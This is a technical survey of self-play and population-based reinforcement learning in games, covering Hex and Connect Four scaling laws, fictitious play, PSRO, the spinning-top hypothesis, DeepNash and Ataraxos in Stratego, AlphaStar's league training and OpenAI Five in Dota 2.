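In *Scaling Laws for a Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Model*, Neumann and Gros (2022) found the same kind of curve in Connect Four and in Pentago, where players try to line up five pieces on a board whose quarters rotate. They rate each player's strength as a number γ, such that player i beats player j with probability γᵢ/(γᵢ + γⱼ). The Elo rating is 400 log₁₀ γ, so a steady gain in Elo for each tenfold increase in resources means that γ follows a power law. In both games, γ was proportional to computation raised to the power 0.55 when the network was the best size for the compute budget.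 Ten times the computation therefore added about 220 Elo points, less than half the gain in Hex. They could not explain the difference, but suggest that the games or the network designs may be responsible.

These results support the idea that self-play can keep producing new capability, but the computation required rises rapidly. In Hex, each gain of 500 points multiplies it by ten. The network also has to grow. Each of Jones's training runs eventually levelled off, and Neumann and Gros's fully trained networks played better the larger they were, until they approached perfect play. For each tenfold increase in computation, the best network size rose about fourfold.

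An undersized network may also explain some of the slowdown in AlphaGo Zero. Neumann and Gros point to the long, nearly flat ends of the AlphaGo Zero and AlphaZero training curves. If the rule they found in small games carried over, a network up to 100 times larger would have been stronger after the same amount of computation. They caution that the rule may not carry over, because Go is a much larger game and DeepMind used a different type of network.

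### When larger networks play worse

In later experiments, Neumann and Gros (*AlphaZero Neural Scaling and Zipf's Law*, 2024) found games where a larger network could play worse. In checkers and in Oware, a game of capturing seeds, strength first rose with network size and then fell. Oware networks trained with different settings became stronger, so the programs had not reached perfect play.

Neumann and Gros trace the problem to how these games end. Players keep removing pieces, so many different games finish in the same few nearly empty positions. These positions come up often in training, although they matter little because even a weak search can play them well. In Oware, larger networks predicted results more accurately than smaller ones from late positions but less accurately from early positions, where accuracy matters most. The largest network's error on early positions fell, levelled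 off and then rose, while its error on late positions kept falling.

It had therefore forgotten part of what it had learned, even though a search chose every move in its training games. Neumann and Gros hypothesize that this happens because the likely result from an early position changes as play improves, so the network's targets keep changing, whereas the result of a late position is nearly fixed. Removing late positions from the training data did not solve the problem, and the evidence for checkers is less clear than for Oware. They also note that chess and Go do not narrow towards the end in the same way.

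### KataGo and Leela Chess Zero today

Two open-source projects have run this kind of training for much longer than DeepMind did. One of them, the Go program KataGo, completed a run of about five months in June 2020. That run passed the final strength of the project's 19-day run from 2019 after 12 to 14 days and finished more than 700 Elo points above it. Volunteers have continued the training since November 2020 by generating games on their own computers.

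KataGo is still getting stronger. Its volunteers had produced about 60 million training games by April 2024 and 106 million by mid-November 2026. The strongest network with a reliable rating was an older one in April 2024 and a larger one trained by outside contributors in July 2026. By mid-November, the newest network was the strongest.

KataGo's recent gains come only partly from more self-play. Its developers introduced new network designs in 2023 and 2024 and switched self-play to transformers, the type of network behind most language models, in August 2026. In September, they reported that training problems were probably still limiting the transformers' performance. A contributor had released a strong network in March, trained mostly on KataGo's existing games with a new optimiser, the procedure that adjusts a network's weights. This suggests that those games still contained useful information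 that earlier networks had not learned.

KataGo's developers warn that its ratings may be slightly inflated because the networks play only one another. The developers include a variety of networks to reduce the risk of rock-paper-scissors effects. The main ratings come from games in which each network gets the same amount of search rather than the same amount of time, which favours large, slow networks.

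It is harder to tell whether self-play is still strengthening Leela Chess Zero, a volunteer project modelled on AlphaZero. By June 2025, it had played more than 2.5 billion games against itself and was adding about a million a day. The project has used transformers since 2022, and by late 2024 it was training most of its playing networks on stored games from earlier self-play runs. A new network may therefore be stronger because of a better design rather than better opponents.

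Competition results do not separate the two either, because rival programs are also improving. Leela last beat Stockfish in the final of the Top Chess Engine Championship in 2020. It usually finished second after that but came third in the 2026 season. One user in a forum discussion of the project's *Lc0 Blog Post* put the gain from replacing an older network with a transformer at 270 Elo points, but concluded from Leela's fifth place in another championship that conventional programs had gained more.

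## Why self-play goes in circles, and what training against a population guarantees

AlphaGo Zero's strength rose smoothly, but the coevolution experiments of the 1990s often ended in cycles. Game theorists have studied a version of this problem since about 1950. Their results help explain which games cause self-play to cycle, and what a learner gains from training against its past opponents as well as its current one.

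### Fictitious play

George Brown proposed fictitious play in 1949 as a computer algorithm for solving two-player zero-sum games, according to *Complexity Theory, Game Theory, and Economics* (2018). In every round, each player chooses the best response to the average of everything the opponent has played so far. DeepMind's StarCraft II program AlphaStar later used a version that favours the past opponents that are hardest for the learner to beat.

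Suppose two players use this rule for rock-paper-scissors, with a win worth 1 and a loss −1. Both start with rock, and both keep their current move unless another is strictly better. They have the same history, so they always make the same move. After one round the average is all rock, and both switch to paper. After one rock and three papers, scissors would earn 0.5 per game against the average and paper only 0.25, so both switch to scissors. The game continues in runs of the same move:

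| Move | Length of run | Rock, paper, scissors so far | What a best response to the average earns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rock | 1 | 1, 0, 0 | 1.00 |
| Paper | 3 | 1, 3, 0 | 0.50 |
| Scissors | 6 | 1, 3, 6 | 0.30 |
| Rock | 9 | 10, 3, 6 | 0.21 |
| Paper | 12 | 10, 15, 6 | 0.16 |
| Scissors | 15 | 10, 15, 21 | 0.13 |

The moves still cycle, but each run of the same move is only three rounds longer than the last, so it makes up a shrinking share of the history. The average approaches one third of each move, which is the Nash equilibrium. After 10,000 rounds, a best response to the average earns only about 0.008 per game. However long training continues, an opponent who can predict the latest move wins every time. A learner that uses fictitious play therefore has to play the average of its past policies rather than its newest one.

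Julia Robinson proved in 1951 that the averages converge to equilibrium in every two-player zero-sum game with a finite number of strategies. Lloyd Shapley showed in 1964 that they can fail to converge in other games. His example works like rock-paper-scissors, except that the winner gets 2, the loser gets 1 and a draw gives both players nothing. If one player starts with rock and the other with scissors, under the same rule for ties, they play that pair of moves for 1 round, the next pair for 3, and later pairs for 9, 24 and 63. Each run is about 2.6 times as long as the one before, so it makes up about 60% of the history by the time it ends, and the averages never settle.

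Even where fictitious play converges, it can be very slow. For a game with m strategies for one player and n for the other, Robinson's proof limits the error after t rounds to a multiple of t^(−1/(m+n−2)). With ten strategies each, halving that limit takes about 260,000 times as many rounds. In 1959 Samuel Karlin conjectured a rate of t^(−1/2), which would mean only four times as many rounds to halve the error. The example above converges at this rate, and *Do Not Discretize, Optimize* (2026) notes that other researchers have confirmed the same rate for a generalised form of rock-paper-scissors.

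Karlin's strong conjecture is false in general. Daskalakis and Pan (2014), in *A Counter-Example to Karlin's Strong Conjecture for Fictitious Play*, found games in which fictitious play converges far more slowly than conjectured if an adversary breaks ties. Wang (2025), in *Tie-breaking Agnostic Lower Bound for Fictitious Play*, constructed a game with ten strategies per player and no ties after the first step, in which the error shrinks no faster than t^(−1/3). *Arbitrarily Slow Polynomial Convergence of Fictitious Play* (2026) shows that the exponent can be arbitrarily close to zero, even without ties.

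### Separating skill from cycles

Balduzzi and colleagues prove that any two-player zero-sum game in which both sides choose from the same policies is the sum of a transitive game and a cyclic one. For a table of results, both parts can be calculated from the row averages. Let A(i, j) be policy i's average score against policy j, so that A(j, i) = −A(i, j). Policy i's rating, r(i), is the average of row i. The transitive part of each result is the rating difference, r(i) − r(j), and the cyclic part is the remainder.

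Suppose three policies play each other, with a win worth 1 and a loss worth −1. An average score of 0.7 then means winning 85% of games, if there are no draws.

| | Against A | Against B | Against C | Rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 0.7 | −0.1 | 0.2 |
| B | −0.7 | 0 | 0.7 | 0 |
| C | 0.1 | −0.7 | 0 | −0.2 |

A has the highest rating and C the lowest, yet C narrowly beats A. Subtracting the rating differences leaves a game of rock-paper-scissors:

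| Pairing | Score | Rating difference | Cyclic part |
|---|---|---|---|
| A against B | 0.7 | 0.2 | 0.5 |
| B against C | 0.7 | 0.2 | 0.5 |
| A against C | −0.1 | 0.4 | −0.5 |

Suppose a learner starts as C and keeps switching to the best response to its current policy. With the full results, it switches from C to B, from B to A, and from A back to C. If only the rating differences counted, the game would be transitive, and the learner would switch to A and stay there. In a transitive game, changing the opponent shifts every policy's score by the same amount, so the same policy is best against everyone, and a learner that beats its last version has improved against all opponents.

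Self-play goes in circles only when the cyclic part is large enough to make a weaker policy beat a stronger one. If the cyclic part were 0.3 instead of 0.5, A would beat C by 0.1, and the learner would stop at A.

The ratings also depend on which policies are in the table. Adding an exact copy of C lowers A's rating to 0.125 and raises B's to 0.175, so B ranks first even though no policy plays differently. Missing policies can also hide a cycle. Someone who had seen only rock and paper would conclude that paper was the better strategy.

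### Policy-Space Response Oracles

Lanctot, Zambaldi and colleagues (2017), in *A Unified Game-Theoretic Approach to Multiagent Reinforcement Learning*, describe a general method for training against a population, called Policy-Space Response Oracles (PSRO). It starts with one random policy per player and repeats the following loop:

1. Play the policies in the population against one another and record the average results in a table.
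2. Use the table to choose a mixture of policies, such as a Nash equilibrium of the game in which each player picks a policy from the population.
3. Train a new policy by reinforcement learning against opponents drawn from that mixture.
4. Add the new policy to the population.

Several older methods differ only in how they weight the policies they train against. Putting all the weight on the newest policy gives the circling learner above, equal weights give fictitious play, and equilibrium weights give double oracle.

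In the three-policy example, double oracle starts with C and adds B, the best response to it. B beats C, so the equilibrium of these two is always to play B, and the next best response is A. The equilibrium of all three is to play A and C 7/15 of the time each and B 1/15 of the time, which uses the lowest-rated policy as often as the highest-rated one. No policy beats this mixture, so double oracle stops, whereas plain self-play would have gone back to C.

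Double oracle is guaranteed to reach an equilibrium in a finite two-player zero-sum game. Any policy that beats the current mixture is not yet in the population, so the method adds it. There are only finitely many policies to add, and once none beats the mixture, the mixture is an equilibrium of the whole game. Exploitability may not fall at every step. In the example, it is 0.7 with one policy, still 0.7 with two and zero with three. In the worst case, which includes rock-paper-scissors, the method has to add every strategy.

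The guarantee also assumes exact best responses, which reinforcement learning can only approximate. Each one requires a training run, in which the new policy may have to relearn the basics of the game. Filling in the table of results also takes a lot of computation, because the table has Kⁿ entries for n players with K policies each. With 50 policies per player, that is 2,500 entries for two players and 125,000 for three. To reduce these demands, Lanctot and colleagues also tested a version that trains a fixed number of policies in parallel and does not store the table.

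Lanctot and colleagues compared PSRO and its parallel version with neural fictitious self-play, which trains one network to respond to past play and another to imitate the average. They used Leduc poker, a game with six cards. PSRO and its parallel version reduced exploitability faster at first but levelled off, and neural fictitious self-play ended up less exploitable. Lanctot and colleagues think this is because it can learn the right probabilities for each decision, while PSRO picks one policy at the start and keeps it for the whole game. But PSRO and its parallel version won more from weaker fixed opponents.

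Training against a population also reduced overfitting to a particular opponent. Lanctot and colleagues trained pairs of learners together in a game of laser tag, then matched learners from different runs that differed only in their random seeds. The learners' combined score fell by 34% on a small map and 72% on a larger one. With the parallel version of PSRO, it fell by 5.5% and 15%.

Balduzzi and colleagues tested the choice of mixture on Colonel Blotto, in which each player secretly divides ten coins among three areas and wins an area by placing more coins there. Training against the equilibrium or against all past policies equally produced much better results than self-play. Training each policy only against opponents it already beat or tied did better still. But these comparisons used only the final policy from self-play. When the researchers kept every policy from self-play, the collection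 slightly outperformed both the equilibrium and equal-weight methods. In this game, much of the benefit seems to have come from keeping old policies rather than choosing opponents carefully.

### The spinning-top hypothesis

Czarnecki and colleagues propose that games people enjoy have a structure that makes training against a population feasible, even in a game as large as Go, where including every strategy in the population seems impossible. They picture such a game as a spinning top, with skill as its height and the amount of cycling as its width. There are few ways to play perfectly and few ways to lose to everyone, but many mediocre styles that beat one another in circles.

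Czarnecki and colleagues prove that very long cycles exist. Suppose two Go players use their early moves as a code to tell each other which strategy they are following. They then look up the assigned winner in a table, and the other player resigns. Because the table can contain any pattern of results, it can contain a cycle through every strategy. If each player fills half the board in an order that serves as the code, the code can hold about 1,000 bits, so Go has a cycle of at least 2¹⁰⁰⁰ strategies. Nobody trying to win would play this way, and the paper places these strategies in the wide middle of the spinning top.

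For a simplified game, the paper also proves how large a population must be to reach the top layer of strategies. Each strategy in the game beats every strategy in the layers below, so cycles occur only within a layer. The learner keeps a population of fixed size and repeatedly replaces one member with a strategy that beats every member. The population will reach the top if it is at least as large as the largest layer it still has to pass, because once it contains a whole layer, only a strategy from a higher layer can beat all its members. Layers get smaller towards the top, so a learner that starts with some skill, for example from search or human games, needs a smaller population. In a purely transitive game, a population of one is enough, which is ordinary self-play.

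To test the idea, Czarnecki and colleagues studied eight small board games: noughts and crosses, a version in which completing a line loses, Connect Four, 3×3 Hex, and Go and Quoridor on 3×3 and 4×4 boards. For each game they built about 1,000 players from standard search programs, varying the search depth and random seed and including players that tried to lose. They played all pairs against each other, found the Nash equilibrium of the results, and grouped the players used in that equilibrium into the first cluster. They then removed those players and repeated the process with the rest until none remained. A large cluster means many styles are needed at that level of skill.

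In all eight games, the clusters were largest at middle skill levels and smaller towards both extremes. The 900 agents in AlphaStar's StarCraft II league showed a similar pattern. Czarnecki and colleagues then simulated learning by repeatedly replacing the oldest member of a population with the weakest player that beat the population on average. Small populations went in circles, larger ones got further before circling, and almost all populations above a critical size reached the strongest players.

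The samples limit what these results can prove. Noughts and crosses alone has up to about 10⁵⁶⁷ strategies, and nobody can sample them evenly. The spinning top's narrow bottom depends on the players built to lose. Its narrow peak may also be partly a product of the method, because random seeds change a player's moves less when its search is deep enough to settle them. However, in a separate calculation for noughts and crosses that did not use sampling, the guaranteed cycle length also fell quickly as search depth increased. The StarCraft II sample is the least representative, since AlphaStar's developers had trained each agent to beat earlier ones. Czarnecki and colleagues call it "heavily skewed" and say it describes AlphaStar's league rather than StarCraft II itself.

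Some games do not fit the pattern at all. In Colonel Blotto, the clusters kept growing as skill increased, because a strong player has to mix unpredictably among more and more ways of dividing the coins. Kuhn poker, a three-card game, looked similar. Both involve hidden choices or cards, so a learner may not be able to escape the cycles by getting better in games where good play depends on being unpredictable.

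### DeepNash and Stratego

Stratego is an extreme example of such a game. Each player secretly arranges 40 pieces and tries to capture the other's flag, and a piece's type stays hidden until it fights. Population methods are hard to use here because training best responses is slow and an equilibrium may need an enormous number of policies. Fictitious play needs an average of past policies, which a neural network can only approximate. In *Mastering the Game of Stratego with Model-Free Multiagent Reinforcement Learning*, Perolat, de Vylder and colleagues (2022) instead changed the learning rule so that the current policy itself would converge.

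Their program, DeepNash, charges each player for moving away from a reference policy. If a player chooses action a with probability π(a) and the reference policy chooses it with probability ρ(a), the player's reward falls by

η log(π(a)/ρ(a)),

and the opponent's reward rises by the same amount. The constant η sets the strength of the charge. For a fixed reference, learning in a simple matrix game settles at a single point instead of circling. That point is not yet an equilibrium of the original game, so it becomes the new reference, and the process starts again.

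Perolat and colleagues illustrate this with matching pennies, in which two players each show heads or tails. One wins if the coins match and the other if they differ, so the equilibrium is for both to show heads half the time. They start with a reference that shows heads 99.9% of the time and set η to 0.2. Learning settles with the first player showing heads 90% of the time and the second 26%. Using those figures as the next reference gives 47% and 39%, and repeating the process gives 48% and 50%. A larger η makes each stage settle faster but keeps it closer to the reference, so it takes more stages to approach the equilibrium.

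DeepNash learned Stratego from scratch through self-play, without search. It won at least 97% of its games against each of eight existing programs. It also won 42 of 50 ranked games against people on the online games site Gravon, where it ranked third. These results don't measure how close DeepNash came to equilibrium, because that would require computing a best response to it, which is infeasible in Stratego.

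Sokota, Vinitsky and colleagues (2025), in *Scalable Decision Making for Games of Imperfect Information*, argue that the Gravon results overstated DeepNash's strength. Most strong players had left the site, and DeepNash's opponents did not know they were facing a program with a fixed strategy whose weaknesses they could exploit repeatedly. At the 2023 world championship, DeepNash won 19 demonstration games and lost nine. Its losses included games against most of the highest-ranked players who tried it.

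Sokota and colleagues' own program, Ataraxos, played 20 games of Stratego against Pim Niemeijer, a four-time world champion. It won 15, drew four and lost one. Niemeijer knew the program would not adapt and had three weeks to look for weaknesses, so the match tested exploitability better than one-off games would. A single human may still miss weaknesses that a trained adversary would find. The team also built a program for Barrage, a version of Stratego with eight pieces per player, that beat three of the four top-ranked players.

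Ataraxos also learns through self-play with a penalty for straying from a reference policy, but its reference is close to random play and the penalty weakens over time. The learning steps shrink along with it, which damps the cycles. When Sokota and colleagues weakened the penalty too slowly, the program remained undertrained. When they weakened it too quickly, the program improved fast but then became predictable, lost much of its ability to learn and was often easy to exploit. Training took about 160 million games and cost less than $8,000, compared with 5.5 billion games and, by their estimate, $3 million to $4.5 million for DeepNash.

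Ataraxos also searches before each move, which raised its rating from 2,095 to 2,218. The search estimates the opponent's hidden pieces, plays out possible continuations, and makes one more learning update that applies only to the current decision. When Sokota and colleagues let the search move away from the trained policy without restriction, the rating fell to 1,733, because the search had overfitted to quirks of the program's own play that other opponents did not share.

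Self-play can sometimes work in hidden-information games without such a method. *Superhuman AI for Generals.io Using Self-Play Reinforcement Learning* (Straka, Lisý and Schmid, 2026) describes a program trained by ordinary self-play for a strategy game in which players cannot see the whole map. It beat the two strongest human players 189 games to 67 and 32 to 18. Its best version used a running average of the network's weights over training, which resembles the averaging in fictitious play, except that fictitious play averages policies rather than weights. Self-play can therefore reach superhuman strength even when the cyclic part of a game is a serious problem in theory.

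### Equilibrium as a ceiling

In a two-player zero-sum game where both sides have equal chances, no opponent can beat an equilibrium policy on average. Once self-play reaches equilibrium, it therefore produces no further improvement, and PSRO with exact best responses finds no better response to add to its population. Successful training in a fixed game of this kind ends in a plateau. A stronger learning method or a larger population can reach the equilibrium sooner, but cannot raise the plateau.

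Some improvement is still possible after reaching an equilibrium, such as winning more from weak opponents. Balduzzi and colleagues point out that if a game gained a move that always forced a draw, an equilibrium would be trivial to find, but all the game's other strategies and counter-strategies would remain to be discovered. Their variant that trains policies against opponents they already beat can keep finding stronger ways to exploit particular opponents after the population contains an equilibrium. But exploiting opponents is a different goal from becoming harder to beat, and it depends on opponents making mistakes. An equilibrium policy can also lose individual games. Perolat and colleagues note that even at an exact equilibrium, DeepNash might occasionally lose to much weaker programs, because a risky attack sometimes works.

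When a program's results level off, they don't show whether it is playing as well as possible or has just stopped learning. Exploitability, which measures how much the program would lose to the strongest counter-strategy, would distinguish the two cases, but researchers can compute it exactly only in small games such as Leduc poker, not in Stratego.

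## League training in StarCraft II and Dota 2

StarCraft II is a strategy game with hidden information, like Stratego, but both players act in real time. DeepMind's program AlphaStar reached the top human league in 2019 by training against a population of opponents, some of which existed only to expose its weaknesses. OpenAI Five, which beat the world champions at Dota 2 the same year, relied mostly on ordinary self-play.

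### Why plain self-play struggles in StarCraft II

In StarCraft II, two players gather resources, construct buildings and train armies, and a player who loses every building loses the game. Each plays one of three races (Terran, Protoss or Zerg), which have different units. Some units beat one another in a loop, which DeepMind's *AlphaStar* (2019) illustrates with three Protoss units, the Void Ray, the Stalker and the Immortal. Some strategies are also easier to improve than others. A learner gets good at the easy ones first, so the others look worse by comparison, and it abandons them before learning to use them properly.

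Players see only the parts of the map near their own units and buildings. They can send a unit to scout, but otherwise they have to guess what the opponent is preparing.

Self-play also has difficulty discovering strategies that require long plans. *Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning* (Vinyals, Babuschkin et al., 2019) estimates that a player has about 10²⁶ possible actions at each step, and a game takes thousands of actions. Suppose a policy has learned to fight with ground units. To find out whether aircraft would be better, it has to put up the right buildings, produce the aircraft and fly them well. Random variation almost never produces the whole sequence, and a half-learned attempt loses more games than the ground army does. Playing against a copy of itself doesn't help the policy, because the copy hasn't learned to use aircraft either.

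### Starting from human games

Unlike AlphaGo Zero, which started from random play, AlphaStar started by imitating people. Vinyals and colleagues trained its networks to predict human actions in 971,000 games played by the top 22% of players, then refined them on 16,000 wins by much stronger players. Imitation alone produced agents that ranked above 84% of human players.

Human games also shaped the reinforcement learning that followed. The main agents could take as input a summary of the strategy from one human game, including the first 20 units and buildings, and sometimes earned extra reward for following it. Training also penalized every agent when its action probabilities moved away from those of the imitation policy.

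### The league

The league had 12 learners, with one main agent, one main exploiter and two league exploiters for each of the three races. At intervals, the system froze a copy of a learner and added it to the league as a permanent opponent.

| Learner | Opponents | When a copy joins the league | Return to the imitation policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main agent | 35% current main agents, 50% all past players, 15% past main exploiters and past main agents it can no longer beat | every 2 billion steps | never |
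| Main exploiter | current main agents, or sometimes their past versions if it wins under 20% of games | when it beats all three main agents in over 70% of games, or after 4 billion steps | every time |
| League exploiter | all past players | when it beats every player in the league in over 70% of games, or after 2 billion steps | 25% of the time |

At the learners' usual speed, 2 billion steps took about 11 hours.

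Only the main agents have to be strong against everyone. A main exploiter can succeed with a single trick, such as an early attack that the current main agents fail to stop, even if other opponents would stop it easily. The main agents then keep facing a frozen copy of that exploiter until they can deal with it. In Rock Paper Shotgun's *I spoke to Google about their AI that can play at StarCraft*, Dario Wünsch, a professional player who worked on the project, shows a match in which AlphaStar plugged a gap in its defensive wall with a single unit. Oriol Vinyals, one of AlphaStar's developers, attributes this especially to the exploiters, since one of them would probably have slipped through the gap.

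League exploiters are trained to find strategies that no player in the league can counter. Resetting exploiters to the imitation policy restarts their search from the full range of human strategies instead of letting them refine the last strategy they found.

### Choosing past opponents

Fictitious play gives every past opponent equal weight. In a large league, this wastes many games on old players that the learner almost always beats. AlphaStar used prioritised fictitious self-play instead. If the learner beats opponent i with probability xᵢ, it meets that opponent with probability

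(1 − xᵢ)^p / Σⱼ (1 − xⱼ)^p,

where the sum runs over all the candidate opponents. A larger p concentrates more games on the hardest ones. With p = 2 and three opponents, the shares are:

| Learner's win rate x | Weight (1 − x)² | Share of games | Share if the weight is x(1 − x) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.01 | 1% | 18% |
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 28% | 50% |
| 0.2 | 0.64 | 71% | 32% |

The weights add up to 0.90, so the hardest opponent gets 0.64/0.90, or 71% of the games.

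The rule matters most for rare counter-strategies. Suppose a learner wins every game against 99 opponents and loses every game to the hundredth. With equal weights, it would face that last opponent in only one game in a hundred. Under the prioritised rule, it would play no one else until it started to win.

An opponent can also be too strong to learn from. Main exploiters and struggling main agents therefore sampled opponents with weight x(1 − x), where x is the probability of winning. This weight is the variance of the reward and favours evenly matched opponents.

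### Results against people

Each of the 12 learners trained for 44 days on 32 Google TPU chips, and the league accumulated almost 900 players. The main agents then played anonymously on Battle.net, the game's official online service, with limits on how fast they could act and how much of the map they could view at once. Their final ratings were 6,275 for Protoss, 6,048 for Terran and 5,835 for Zerg, above 99.8% of ranked human players. The imitation agents had averaged 3,699. AlphaStar was still not the best player in the world, since the same method rated Wünsch at 6,334.

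Vinyals and colleagues point out that these games do not directly measure whether people could exploit AlphaStar by playing it repeatedly. Opponents did not know that they were facing AlphaStar, and each final agent played only 30 games. An earlier round of testing ended after some players noticed, according to Scientific American, that three accounts had played exactly the same number of games over a similar period.

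AlphaStar's first public matches also lacked repeated play against the same agent. In December 2018, a preliminary version with looser limits beat the professionals Wünsch and Grzegorz Komincz by five games to nil each. DeepMind used a different agent in each game, so, as The Escapist observes, the players could not apply what they had learned about an agent in a rematch. Komincz later beat a prototype with a restricted camera view. *AlphaStar AI goes 10-1 against human pros in demonstration* (2019) attributes his win to careful scouting and an army of Immortals, which overpowered the program's mass of Stalkers.

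### What each part of the league contributed

Vinyals and colleagues tested parts of AlphaStar's method in smaller experiments, with Protoss against Protoss on one map. These ran for 10 billion steps, or about two days at the full run's speed. The ratings are on AlphaStar's scale, where a program that never acts scores 0. The population score measures how well a league does against rival leagues when each uses its equilibrium mixture of players.

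| League | Main agents' rating | Population score |
|---|---|---|
| Main agents only | 1,540 | 6% |
| With main exploiters | 1,693 | 35% |
| With main and league exploiters | 1,824 | 62% |

Exploiters therefore improved both the main agents and the league as a whole. Another experiment used only main agents and varied their opponents:

| Training opponents | Rating | Lowest win rate against past versions |
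|---|---|---|
| Half current agents, half prioritised past players | 1,540 | 71% |
| Current agents only (self-play) | 1,519 | 46% |
| Prioritised past players only | 1,273 | about 70% |
| Past players with equal weights | 1,143 | about 70% |

Plain self-play came within 21 points of the best rating, but its agents won an average of only 46% of games against whichever past version was hardest for them. The ratings alone would not have shown this forgetting. Training only against past players prevented most of it but produced much weaker agents. Mixing the two methods avoided the forgetting and kept nearly all the speed of self-play.

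Human data made the largest difference:

| Use of human data | Rating |
|---|---|
| None | 149 |
| Imitation only, without reinforcement learning | 936 |
| Reinforcement learning that starts from imitation | 1,020 |
| With a penalty for leaving the imitation policy | 1,400 |
| With summaries of human strategies as well | 1,540 |

Reinforcement learning from the imitation policy added only 84 points, while the penalty added another 380. This suggests that the penalty kept agents from losing useful human strategies during training.

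Without human data, the program rated below the game's built-in "very easy" opponent, which scored 418. This is strong evidence that exploration was a serious obstacle, but the experiment was too short to prove that self-play from scratch could never work. The test opponents had also been trained using human data, which may have favoured agents familiar with human strategies.

### Whether the league went in circles

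Vinyals and colleagues checked whether training was cycling through the same strategies by playing all the league's members against one another. The main agents' ratings rose steadily. At each stage of training, the equilibrium mixture of all players so far put most of its weight on recent ones. One player, for example, entered the mixture on day 20 and dropped out five days later because newer players dominated it. If old strategies had kept returning, older players should have kept more of the weight.

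In AlphaStar's league, some groups of three players formed rock-paper-scissors loops, in which each player beat the next at least 70% of the time. About 3 million of these loops included an exploiter, and only about 200 consisted entirely of main agents. Exploiters outnumbered main agents, but not by enough to explain this difference. If a quarter of the players were main agents, about one in 64 groups of three would contain only main agents, but only about one in 15,000 loops did. The main agents therefore mostly improved transitively, even though the league as a whole contained many loops.

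This evidence comes from inside the league, so it shows historical rather than global progress. As a partial check against outside opponents, Vinyals and colleagues separately trained agents to follow 17 chosen strategies, and the main agents got better against them over time. One strategy was a cannon rush, in which a Protoss player attacks early by building defensive cannons near the enemy's base. But *A Robust and Opponent-Aware League Training Method for StarCraft II* (Huang, Wu and colleagues, 2023) cites published Battle.net games in which strong players easily beat AlphaStar with uncommon strategies such as this one. Getting better against agents trained to follow a strategy therefore does not guarantee success against people who use it.

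The main exploiters became less successful as training went on, and the reason is also disputed. Vinyals and colleagues take the decline as a sign that the main agents were becoming more robust, but later replications suggest that the exploiters may have become too weak to find the main agents' remaining flaws.

### OpenAI Five

In Dota 2, two teams of five heroes try to destroy a structure in each other's base. A game lasts about 45 minutes, and each hero makes about 20,000 decisions. *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Berner, Brockman and colleagues, 2019) describes how OpenAI Five learned the game without any human games to imitate. A copy of the same network controlled each of the five heroes.

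In 80% of its training games, OpenAI Five played its current version, and in 20% it played past versions. The past games were meant to stop it from forgetting how to handle strategies that its latest version no longer used. Each past version i had a score qᵢ, and the system chose it with probability pᵢ, proportional to e^(qᵢ). Whenever the learner beat that version, its score fell by

0.01 / (N pᵢ),

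where N is the number of past versions. Dividing by pᵢ compensates for the fact that some versions play more often than others. Averaged over many games, a version's score falls at a rate that depends on how often the learner beats it and not on how often they meet. Easy opponents fade from training and hard ones remain, much as in AlphaStar's league, but there were no exploiters.

OpenAI Five also depended on human knowledge. Its designers rewarded it for intermediate achievements such as collecting resources, and wrote scripts to decide which items it bought. They also changed the game to help it explore. Roshan, a powerful neutral monster, killed the agents early in training, which would have taught them to avoid it. The designers randomised Roshan's health so that the agents could sometimes kill it.

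OpenAI's final Dota 2 program trained for 180 days, spread over ten months, and used up to 1,536 GPUs for learning. The Register's *What does it take for an OpenAI bot to best Dota 2* (2018) reports that an early version played about 180 years of games a day. It could play only 17 of the game's 117 heroes. In August 2018, it lost both its games at The International, Dota 2's annual championship. From October it won all 12 of its major games against professional teams, ending with a 2–0 win over the world champions, OG, in April 2019.

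OpenAI then opened OpenAI Five to the public for four days, partly to find out whether people could exploit it. OpenAI had expected its earlier one-on-one program to be exploitable through clever strategies. OpenAI Five won 7,215 of 7,257 games (99.4%), but opponents abandoned 3,140 of the games it won, often because they were losing. It won 99.0% of the completed games.

According to GamesBeat's *OpenAI's Dota 2 bot defeated 99.4% of players in public matches*, the first human win came after 459 games. One team later won ten in a row. According to ONE Esports' *OpenAI's bots trounced humans 7215 to 42 in Dota 2*, the team avoided group fights and attacked along one of the map's three lanes. It intercepted the program's creeps, the small computer-controlled soldiers that march towards the enemy base, because its own buildings were much harder to damage without creeps nearby. Its players also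 used invisibility to attack buildings and escape.

Greg Brockman, then OpenAI's chief technology officer, said nobody had found an easy exploit like those that defeat hand-programmed opponents. The ten wins show that a repeatable counter-strategy still existed, although most of the 3,193 teams never won a game. Brockman thought the program could learn to deal with invisibility, but that more training would not fix weaknesses in its scripts.

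OpenAI Five's training also plateaued. Its designers repeatedly changed the network and the game during the ten months of training, transferring what the program had learned each time. When they trained a new program from scratch on the final version, it took two months and about a fifth of the computation to win more than 98% of games against OpenAI Five. It was still improving when they stopped. Both programs used self-play, so a shortage of good opponents probably doesn't explain the first program's plateau. Berner and colleagues attribute it to the repeated transfers. They did not test the new program against people, and its high win rate against one related program may not carry over to other opponents.

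The new run also showed that self-play can make a program worse. The agents' rating against fixed reference opponents fell when they began to buy the Divine Rapier, an item that drops to the ground when its owner dies and can be picked up by either team. With the item banned, the rating kept rising. Berner and colleagues suspect that the item made rewards too variable for the agents to predict.

OpenAI Five shows that a complex game with hidden information does not necessarily require a league. Nobody trained a comparable league for Dota 2, so it is unknown whether exploiters would have helped. Even in StarCraft II, self-play came close to the best rating among setups that trained only main agents, and its main disadvantage was forgetting.

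### Replications and later leagues

A league takes a lot of compute partly because most of its learners are never meant to be the final product. Nine of AlphaStar's 12 learners were exploiters, and each used as many chips as a main agent. Zhang and colleagues note that using three types of agent greatly increases the resources needed for training.

Han, Xiong and colleagues (2020), in *TStarBot-X*, tried to reproduce the method at Tencent with far less computation:

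| | AlphaStar | TStarBot-X |
|---|---|---|
| Races | all three | Zerg |
| Maps | 4 | 1 |
| Processors for the networks | 3,072 TPU cores | 144 GPUs |
| Simultaneous games | 192,000 | 6,720 |
| Length of training | 44 days | 57 days |

Their first league copied AlphaStar's set-up closely. The main agent kept improving, but in several repetitions it settled on one of two early attacks within a few days. This was partly because each time an exploiter was reset to the imitation policy, it had to catch up with a main agent that had never stopped training. Giving the exploiters as many steps as AlphaStar's would have taken more than ten days per attempt. With fewer steps they could hardly catch up, and the gap widened as the main agent improved. Earlier coevolution researchers had described a similar problem, which they called disengagement.

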